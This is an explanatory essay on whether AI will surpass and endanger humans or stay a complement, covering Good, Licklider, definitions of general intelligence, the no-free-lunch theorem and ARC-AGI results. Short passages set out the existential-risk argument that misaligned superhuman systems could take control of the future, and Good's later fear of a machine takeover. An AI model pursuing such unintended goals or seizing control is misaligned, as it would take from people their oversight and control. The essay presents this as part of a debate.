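# Will AI outperform humans in general and threaten their existence, or remain a complement in narrow, data-heavy tasks?

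## The two views and the separate questions inside them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that take people thought, such as translating a letter, proving a theorem or planning a route. Its practitioners and critics disagree about where it will lead. On the replacement view, AI will outperform humans at nearly all tasks, which endangers their survival or their control over the future. On the complement view, AI will excel only at certain kinds of task, mainly those with plenty of data or a well-defined problem, so it will add to human work more than replace it.

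Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traced two such rival accounts back to the beginnings of the field in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the difference between them used to be academic but has become practical. People who expect AI to take over everything within a few years might reasonably rush to build wealth before their skills lose value, while those who expect it to amplify people, as Narayanan does, would spend those years learning skills that complement it.

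### How current systems work

Older software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Most current AI systems are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose output depends on adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. These models are usually neural networks. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, Barrat describes a neural network as a set of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numeric "weight" that expresses its strength. Training automatically adjusts these weights until the output improves by some measure, and a trained model is the network with the resulting weights. Engineers can read every weight and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

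Chatbots first learn to predict text that people wrote. The training program shows the model a passage up to a certain word, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the word that came next more probable. Over an enormous number of these steps, the model learns grammar, many facts and some patterns of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

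Reinforcement learning uses scores instead. The model attempts a task, some procedure grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model doesn't need a correct answer to copy, so it can end up better than any human example. The method depends on being able to score attempts, which is easy for a board game or a program with automatic tests and hard for a eulogy or a foreign policy. Developers of today's leading models train them on text first, then use reinforcement learning.

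*Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the board game Go to examine what "narrow" means. A system starts out as a learning algorithm, plays against itself a vast number of times, and ends up as a Go-playing algorithm. The post suggests that people who call algorithms narrow may be thinking of the finished Go player, although the learning algorithm that produced it might have learned something else.

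An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on what it observes. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Minton distinguishes agents, which do jobs, from chatbots, which answer questions. A surrounding program runs any command in the model's output, feeds the result back to the model and repeats the process. This lets an agent read files and write, test and correct code without asking permission at each step.

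A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with one another and with people. The research group METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee also notes a general weakness of benchmarks, that they mostly consist of self-contained tasks whose results are easy to verify. In a workplace, tasks depend on one another, the goal may change halfway, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

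### The case for replacement

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that later writers usually drop this condition when they quote the passage.

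Because the definition already demands superiority in every intellectual activity, it is hard to dispute that such a machine could design better machines. It is uncertain whether anyone can build one, and whether each improvement would make the next easier or only use up the easy gains. Good thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could make a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could make an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his forecast that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which it did not.

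The philosopher Dan Williams gives a current version. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reduces what many people in AI safety believe to three claims:

- Within a few years AI systems will probably automate most of the work of building better AI systems, and the feedback will greatly speed up progress. This is recursive self-improvement.
- The process will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
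- Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps with a century's technological progress in a decade.

This is hard to dismiss because there are measured trends, such as METR's, and no known barrier. Williams, himself a sceptic, thinks no responsible sceptic should assume that human abilities rest on some mysterious mechanism that machines could not in principle reproduce.

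None of the three claims is about danger, so the replacement view needs a further argument to get from superintelligence to an existential threat, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the premises of that argument before criticizing it. The first is that nobody knows how to give a powerful AI system a specific goal. The second is that there are theoretical reasons to expect machine learning to produce systems with goals other than the intended ones, which researchers call misalignment. The third is that enough superhuman systems pursuing bad goals could take control of the future away from people. The argument does not require the machines to be malicious or conscious.

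### The case for complementarity

Five years before Good's paper, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He drew on a small study of his own working days in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think by searching for information, calculating, and plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. In one case he needed several hours to put six experiments into comparable form and a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that a sample of one person was inadequate, but concluded that machines could do most of these operations better than people.

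His division of labour followed from that. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, judge the results and handle unlikely situations for which the computer had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data and do the clerical work between decisions. It would also do some pattern-matching and diagnosis, but with "a clearly secondary status". Licklider distinguished this partnership from automation in which people remain only because engineers failed to automate their part, so a system is complementary in his sense only if the person contributes something that leads the work.

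One item on Licklider's list is out of date. Recognising patterns is now among the things neural networks do best, and they learn it from data, without the step-by-step programming that he took to be the computer's main constraint. A defender of the complement view therefore needs more evidence than the tasks machines currently fail at.

The stronger version is based on what jobs consist of. Training works best where there is a lot of data or a reliable score, and most jobs include parts that have neither, such as deciding what is worth doing or settling a disagreement with a client. As AI makes the other parts cheaper, the human part may become more valuable. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still cannot operate without supervision and cannot do every part of any job that existed in 2022, including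 translation and customer support. But this is a demanding test, because AI could fail it and still take over nine tenths of a translator's work, and many translators could lose their jobs as a result.

### Five questions

Each view combines answers to several questions. Two of them are how broad AI's abilities will become and how far above human level they will reach. These are separate, since a chess program can be far better than the world champion and unable to do anything else. A third is how independently AI will act, because a system with superb judgement might still do nothing until someone asks. Whether AI replaces or complements people depends on cost, reliability and law as well as on ability. A system slightly worse than the average worker might take the job if it costs a hundredth as much, and a superhuman one might not if the law requires a human signature. The danger to humanity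 does not depend on what happens to employment. The argument from misalignment rests on capable, independent systems having the wrong goals, and such systems could exist while most people still had jobs.

| Question | Replacement view | Complement view | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How broad will AI's abilities become? | Nearly all tasks, unfamiliar ones included | Certain kinds of task, mainly data-rich or easy to score | Results on unfamiliar tasks; benchmark scores against records of real work |
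| How far above human level? | Far above the best humans almost everywhere | Far above in places, below in others | Direct comparisons with experts; whether gains shrink as tasks get harder |
| How independently will it act? | Agents run long projects and in the end need no direction | People set goals, check results and handle exceptions | Length and reliability of unsupervised work; how often people must step in |
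| Does it replace or complement people? | It substitutes for most human labour | It raises the value of human labour | Employment and wages; trials of people alone, AI alone and both together |
| Does it endanger humanity? | Yes, through extinction or lasting loss of control | No, its harms resemble those of earlier technologies | Tests and incidents in which systems pursue unintended goals; arguments about systems that do not yet exist |

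The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. Researchers can already test breadth, although the choice of measure matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real work lags far behind what benchmark trends predict. Nobody can run a trial on human survival, and the debate about it relies heavily on analogy.

### Positions that mix the answers

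Good himself later changed his answer about human survival but kept his others, and he did not lower his estimate of what ultraintelligent machines could do. His 1965 paper opened by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which Barrat later obtained from Good's assistant, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

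Licklider gave different answers for different periods. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered exclusively human, and he placed the partnership in a long interim before then. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left perhaps 15 years for using the partnership, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The founding text of the complement view is thus compatible with the replacement view's forecast of ability, and differs mainly in the period it covers.

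Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine the answers differently in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today, and they do not claim that progress stops there. Yet they expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations adapt slowly, and they expect people to stay in control. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so even a system that improved its own design could not remove them that way. Narayanan was more guarded in his 2026 keynote. He said the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, makes future effects look very different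 from past ones. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Their opponents also treat the parts as separable. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply from the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses individually. These include slow diffusion, strict speed limits on progress, the dismissal of superintelligence, and the idea that control is enough without alignment. A reader could agree with the forecasters on superintelligence and with Narayanan and Kapoor on diffusion.

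The heads of AI companies also give answers that don't all fall on one side. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that AI could work independently on designing cancer drugs or building software from start to finish, but that this ability gives it no legitimate role in deciding how societies are governed. OpenAI's Sam Altman says that people should not willingly hand such decisions to AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang worries that people may lose that choice, because self-improving systems could outpace anyone's ability to steer them.

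Each of Williams's three claims combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. He accepts the direction, and thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than predicted. If the predictions are wrong only about speed, the replacement view comes true later and people have longer to prepare. But if AI's superiority stays uneven, people may keep some work for good, which is close to what the complement view predicts. Williams considers none of the sceptical arguments decisive, so sceptics must allow that the people they call crazy might be right, and he thinks this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions.

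## What it means for intelligence to be general

People who argue about how broad AI's abilities will become often mean different things by "general" intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the best-known definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. These range from every possible task to only those that people can do and consider important. A chatbot that knows medicine and law but can't learn an unfamiliar board game would meet some of these definitions but not others.

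### Rival definitions

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the broadest definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). For them, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They write it as a sum with one term for every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far. E contains every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one in a million. The sum of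 these weighted rewards, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

A chess program earns a high reward in very few environments, so its total is small. People would score higher but far below the maximum, and Legg and Hutter considered human intelligence too limited to serve as the standard. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The formula also gives no extra weight to the tasks people care about, so a high total would be little help in predicting who keeps a job.

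François Chollet, whose doubts about automation came up earlier, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task may only reflect practice or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. His measure takes a system's skill across a range of tasks and adjusts for the knowledge it started with, the experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. If two systems learn a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million, the first is more intelligent. By this standard, AI could outperform people at every existing job and still be less intelligent than they are. People would then have an advantage whenever the work changed, at least until someone gathered the data to retrain the machine.

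In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified the AI systems of 2023 by performance and generality. To count as general at a given performance level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
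|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None |
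| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures; the chess program Stockfish | None |

On the replacement view, AI will fill the bottom right cell. The complement view is compatible with any number of entries in the narrow column. It is also compatible with entries some way down the general column, because a system that can do "most tasks" may still leave some for people. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from tool to independent agent.

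OpenAI's charter combines properties that the grid separates, defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Someone who predicts AGI in this sense is predicting independent machines that could do most paid work better than people, whereas someone who uses Chollet's definition is predicting only a system that learns quickly.

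### LeCun against Hassabis

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* gives both sides of a public argument in December 2025 between two prominent researchers about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through the tree of possible moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

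Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. He considered a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that has unlimited memory and can run any program.

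A cheap laptop with unlimited memory would also meet this definition, because it could run any learning program that anyone might write, so the definition doesn't distinguish a brain from an ordinary computer. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, similarly reply that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

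Hassabis points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how a brain specialised for survival could design airliners. Whatever people evolved to do, their abilities carry over to many tasks that evolution never selected for.

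### What "no free lunch" rules out

LeCun's side relies on a mathematical result called the no free lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimisation in 1997. In the learning version, every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible problems with each problem counted equally.

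For example, four switches that can each be on or off have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns. A task assigns "yes" or "no" to each pattern, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible tasks, or functions. Suppose a learner sees the right answers for 12 patterns and has to guess the other four. There are 16 ways to fill in those four answers, all consistent with what the learner has seen. For each of the four patterns, "yes" is right in eight of the 16 cases and "no" in the other eight, so every method gets half its guesses right on average across the 16 cases.

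The number of possible functions grows very quickly as inputs are added. Five switches give 32 patterns and about 4.3 billion functions, while ten give 1,024 patterns and a number of functions with 309 digits. No brain can represent more than a tiny fraction of these functions. If a brain has 100 trillion connections and each takes 32 bits to describe, the total is 3.2 quadrillion bits. The full answer table for a single function of 60 switches takes 2^60 bits, about 360 times as much. A few such functions have a pattern that allows a shorter description, but nearly all do not, and no brain or computer of that size could store even one of those.

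So no learner can be good at every function, but almost all of these functions are noise that nobody would want to compute, and useful tasks have structure that a learner can exploit. In the four-switch example, suppose a learner assumes the answer depends only on how many switches are on. That count ranges from zero to four, so 2^5 = 32 of the 65,536 functions fit the assumption. After seeing one pattern for each count, the learner predicts the remaining 11 patterns correctly for all 32 functions. The theorem still holds because the learner averages about 49.98% on the other 65,504 functions, slightly below half.

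A machine could beat people at everything they care about and still be consistent with the theorem, because it would do worse somewhere in the vast set of tasks that nobody wants done. The theorem rules out universal intelligence in the sense of being best at every task, but it does not limit performance on human tasks, which are the ones the replacement view is about.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialists. A system that spends all its energy on one task should outperform one that spreads the same energy over many, and training a model on several tasks at once can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity. They expect an AI built to fold both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than one built only for proteins. But this argument compares systems that use equal energy, and a data centre can use vastly more than a brain.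 Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that a broad system could match the specialist by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. Whether a job is taken by one general system or by many specialised systems working together makes little difference to the worker who loses it.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. The definition in their abstract is slightly narrower, since it includes only the "important" things people can do.

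In either version, the proposed system would surpass people at every human task it set out to learn, a possibility that LeCun's denial of general intelligence might seem to rule out. That is more than Morris and colleagues require of a competent or even an expert general AI. LeCun doubts that language models can reach that level, and he distinguishes intelligence from the desire to dominate. But his case against the term AGI doesn't support the idea that AI will stay confined to data-heavy work.

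Goldfeder and colleagues admit that their proposal doesn't define which tasks are useful, and they name a quantity to measure but give no test for it. They also describe AI as complementary because it can fill gaps in human ability. Their own definition weakens that description, since a system that can learn to exceed people at any task could also do the parts of the work that people now do.

### ARC-AGI as a test case

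To go with his definition, Chollet built a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must infer the rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. Solving a puzzle takes no language or schooling, only basic notions like the idea that objects hold together and can be inside one another. To stop systems from succeeding by memory, Chollet gave each puzzle its own rule and too few examples for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles used for official scores are private.

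The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. It adds that language models that answered without intermediate reasoning did badly regardless of size, while models that reason in steps before answering did much better, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 87.5%. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle says that o3 is not AGI, asked whether this score showed intelligence in the model or a weakness in the test.

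ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the first version's format but requires several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 on the first. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% for a system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best competition entry, which had to run on limited hardware, scored 24%. A year later the winning entry scored 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, according to the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

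Some of this progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its published evidence is a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark. This suggests that the training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they helped. The competition entries are designed specifically for these puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) mentions one with only 76 million adjustable numbers, very small by current standards, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A high score from such a system is little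 evidence of its ability at other tasks.

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player must work them out by exploring and then plan how to win. Most of the mechanics in the private games don't appear in the public ones, which makes the private games harder to prepare for.

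To score each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful human needed by the number the AI needed, caps the result at 1.15 and squares it. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human earns 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

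The foundation also stated that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It isn't the score of an average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure. Even so, the gap between people and machines at launch, though enormous, was clearly smaller than a comparison of 100% with 0.5% suggests.

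### One model, two scores

By September 2026 the gap had closed, at least under one way of running the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes its moves to the game.

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises the record when it grows too long. OpenAI found in July that retaining the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record, so the model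 kept having to work out the game again.

For Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score without the adapter. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness for treating every company's model alike, and thinks a future AGI should manage with notes alone. But human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so Astra's adapter is closer to the conditions people played under. A harness that supplies hints about the games can produce misleading scores. With one that researchers had tuned on public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's adapter provides general memory features without hints or strategy, so the 99.9% score is fair evidence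 of what the model can do with a working memory.

The 99.9% score is not fairly comparable with older results. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. On a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months. Faisal gives newer results from December, though only in a brief news report.

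| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | No score given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | No score given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | No score given |

If these figures are right, Google's model gains even more from an adapter than OpenAI's does, and near-perfect scores are no longer limited to one company.

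ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing much more trial and error than people to solve the games. Instead, Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence against the view that AI can't learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. But the number of moves covers only part of Chollet's definition, which also takes into account what the learner knew beforehand. Before its first game, Astra had already had more training than any person could get through in a lifetime. The run also cost $18,800, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

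Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may one day look back on it as the first AGI. ARC Prize does not make that claim. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, and it accepts that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Calling Astra AGI under OpenAI's own charter would take evidence about most economically valuable work, and under the grid of Morris and colleagues it would take results on most non-physical tasks. Faisal writes that ARC Prize now plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas. That would bring the test closer to measuring the ability Hassabis had in mind when he praised people for inventing chess.

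## The argument that AI's strengths are data and speed

The ease with which GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games is awkward for a popular argument on the complement side, which runs roughly like this:

1. AI excels where examples are plentiful or a program can score results quickly.
2. It needs far more examples than a person does to learn a skill.
3. Much human work offers neither plentiful examples nor a quick score.
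4. So AI's strengths will stay narrow.

The conclusion also requires the assumption that ability gained where data are plentiful doesn't carry over to work where data are scarce. An accountant who learned statistics from textbooks can use it in a firm with two years of patchy records. If AI can do the same, it could become broadly capable even if all three premises are true.

### Search, self-play and known structures

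Speed matters most in chess engines. A traditional engine lists every legal move, every reply to each move and so on, then scores the final positions with a formula that counts things like pieces and king safety. It then works back to the move with the best guaranteed result, assuming that both sides choose their best options. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead six moves, three by each side, means 35^6, or about 1.8 billion positions. With a method called alpha-beta pruning, the engine abandons a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. If it happens to try the best moves first, it has to score only about 86,000 of those positions. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second, using a scoring formula that worked only for chess.

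DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then explores the promising moves and usually finds a better one than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game this way, and training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the actual winner, which improves later searches. After nine hours and 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading engine, winning 155 and losing six. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000, so speed can't explain the result. AlphaZero used no human games, but it did need exact rules for simulating play and a clear winner at the end.

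A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the chain. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and few fields have a comparable archive. It also compares each protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other. The network combines these clues with patterns from the known structures and outputs coordinates for the atoms.

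These cases support the premise that AI's strengths are data and speed. They are weaker evidence that AI will stay limited to narrow tasks, because engineers designed each system for one kind of problem. Language models are a better test of that prediction.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child hears about 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3, a large language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times what the child hears. Listening to them all at 150 words a minute, day and night, would take a person about 140,000 years.

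LeCun objects that this comparison leaves out what a child sees. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes, roughly twice the data in 15 trillion tokens of text. But blind children also learn to speak and reason, so vision can't be the main reason people can learn from so few words.

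Although training takes far more language than a child encounters, a trained model can learn a new notation from two or three examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. Developers can also train a model once and copy it as often as they like, whereas every child starts from the beginning. Chollet's definition therefore gives people an advantage only when work changes in ways that a model can't pick up from instructions and a few examples.

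Training a model to predict the next word in varied text can help it with other tasks because the training rewards procedures that work in many places. The text includes physics solutions, court judgments and reports of software faults, and the most reliable way to predict the last line of a calculation is to do the calculation. No current model could store the answers to all 81 trillion ways of adding one seven-digit number to another, but a procedure for carrying digits takes up little of a network's capacity.

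Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this idea in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), using the board game Othello. They trained a small model to continue lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could still work out the position on the board from the model's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in that position.

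Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their model learned to predict the orbits of simulated planets accurately. When they trained it further to estimate the forces on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that varied with the sample of solar systems. A model trained to predict can learn the underlying mechanism or a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar cases, and the accuracy of its predictions doesn't show which it has learned.

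### Robots and world models

The argument is strongest for physical work. Calculus is easier to automate than a cat's movements, a paradox named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he attributed it to evolution, which refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is recent. Another possible explanation is the supply of data, since the internet contains trillions of words but hardly any records of the forces a hand applies when it folds a shirt.

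In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes absent from the training data. Wheeled robots with two arms put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms, though they sometimes failed. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing such chores, and the rest was from other robots, web images and language. After training on data from about 100 locations, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a version that had also trained there. This is some evidence that physical skills carry over to new homes.

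Commercial robots were more limited that year. The company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory, repeating one task at a fixed station. When 1X began taking orders for NEO, its $20,000 household robot, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. All these accounts come from companies that sell robots. They fit the idea that robots lack data, but that shortage may ease as companies put more robots to work.

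LeCun doubts that language models can close the gap, partly because he thinks their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)^n. With one error per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. But the formula applies only if errors are independent and permanent. A model that reasons in steps can correct a wrong line, and an agent can test its work. The long proofs discussed below would be very hard to explain if errors built up as the formula predicts.

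LeCun also argues that planning requires a world model, a component that predicts the results of the system's possible actions. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he therefore proposed that a system should convert what it observes into a more abstract description and predict how that description will change. The system could then compare the predicted results of different actions before choosing one.

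In 2025, Meta researchers built a system of this kind, V-JEPA 2. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It guided robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the data, and the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in place in 65% to 80% of attempts. If this approach works on harder tasks, AI will become broader even if LeCun is right about language models.

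### Objections in principle

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that expertise doesn't consist of applying rules to facts. A rule applies only in suitable situations, so a machine needs a second rule to recognise those situations, a third to recognise when the second applies, and so on. People avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and shared way of life let them see what matters without working it out.

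Dreyfus was right about many weaknesses of the AI programs of his day, which relied on explicit rules. Neural networks avoid the regress of needing rules for applying other rules, because nobody has to write rules for what is relevant. Dreyfus recognised this difference but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared their needs and bodily experience. Current models hold conversations and prove theorems without a body, so either these tasks don't require bodily experience or people have written enough about theirs for a model to learn from. His doubt still has some force for robots.

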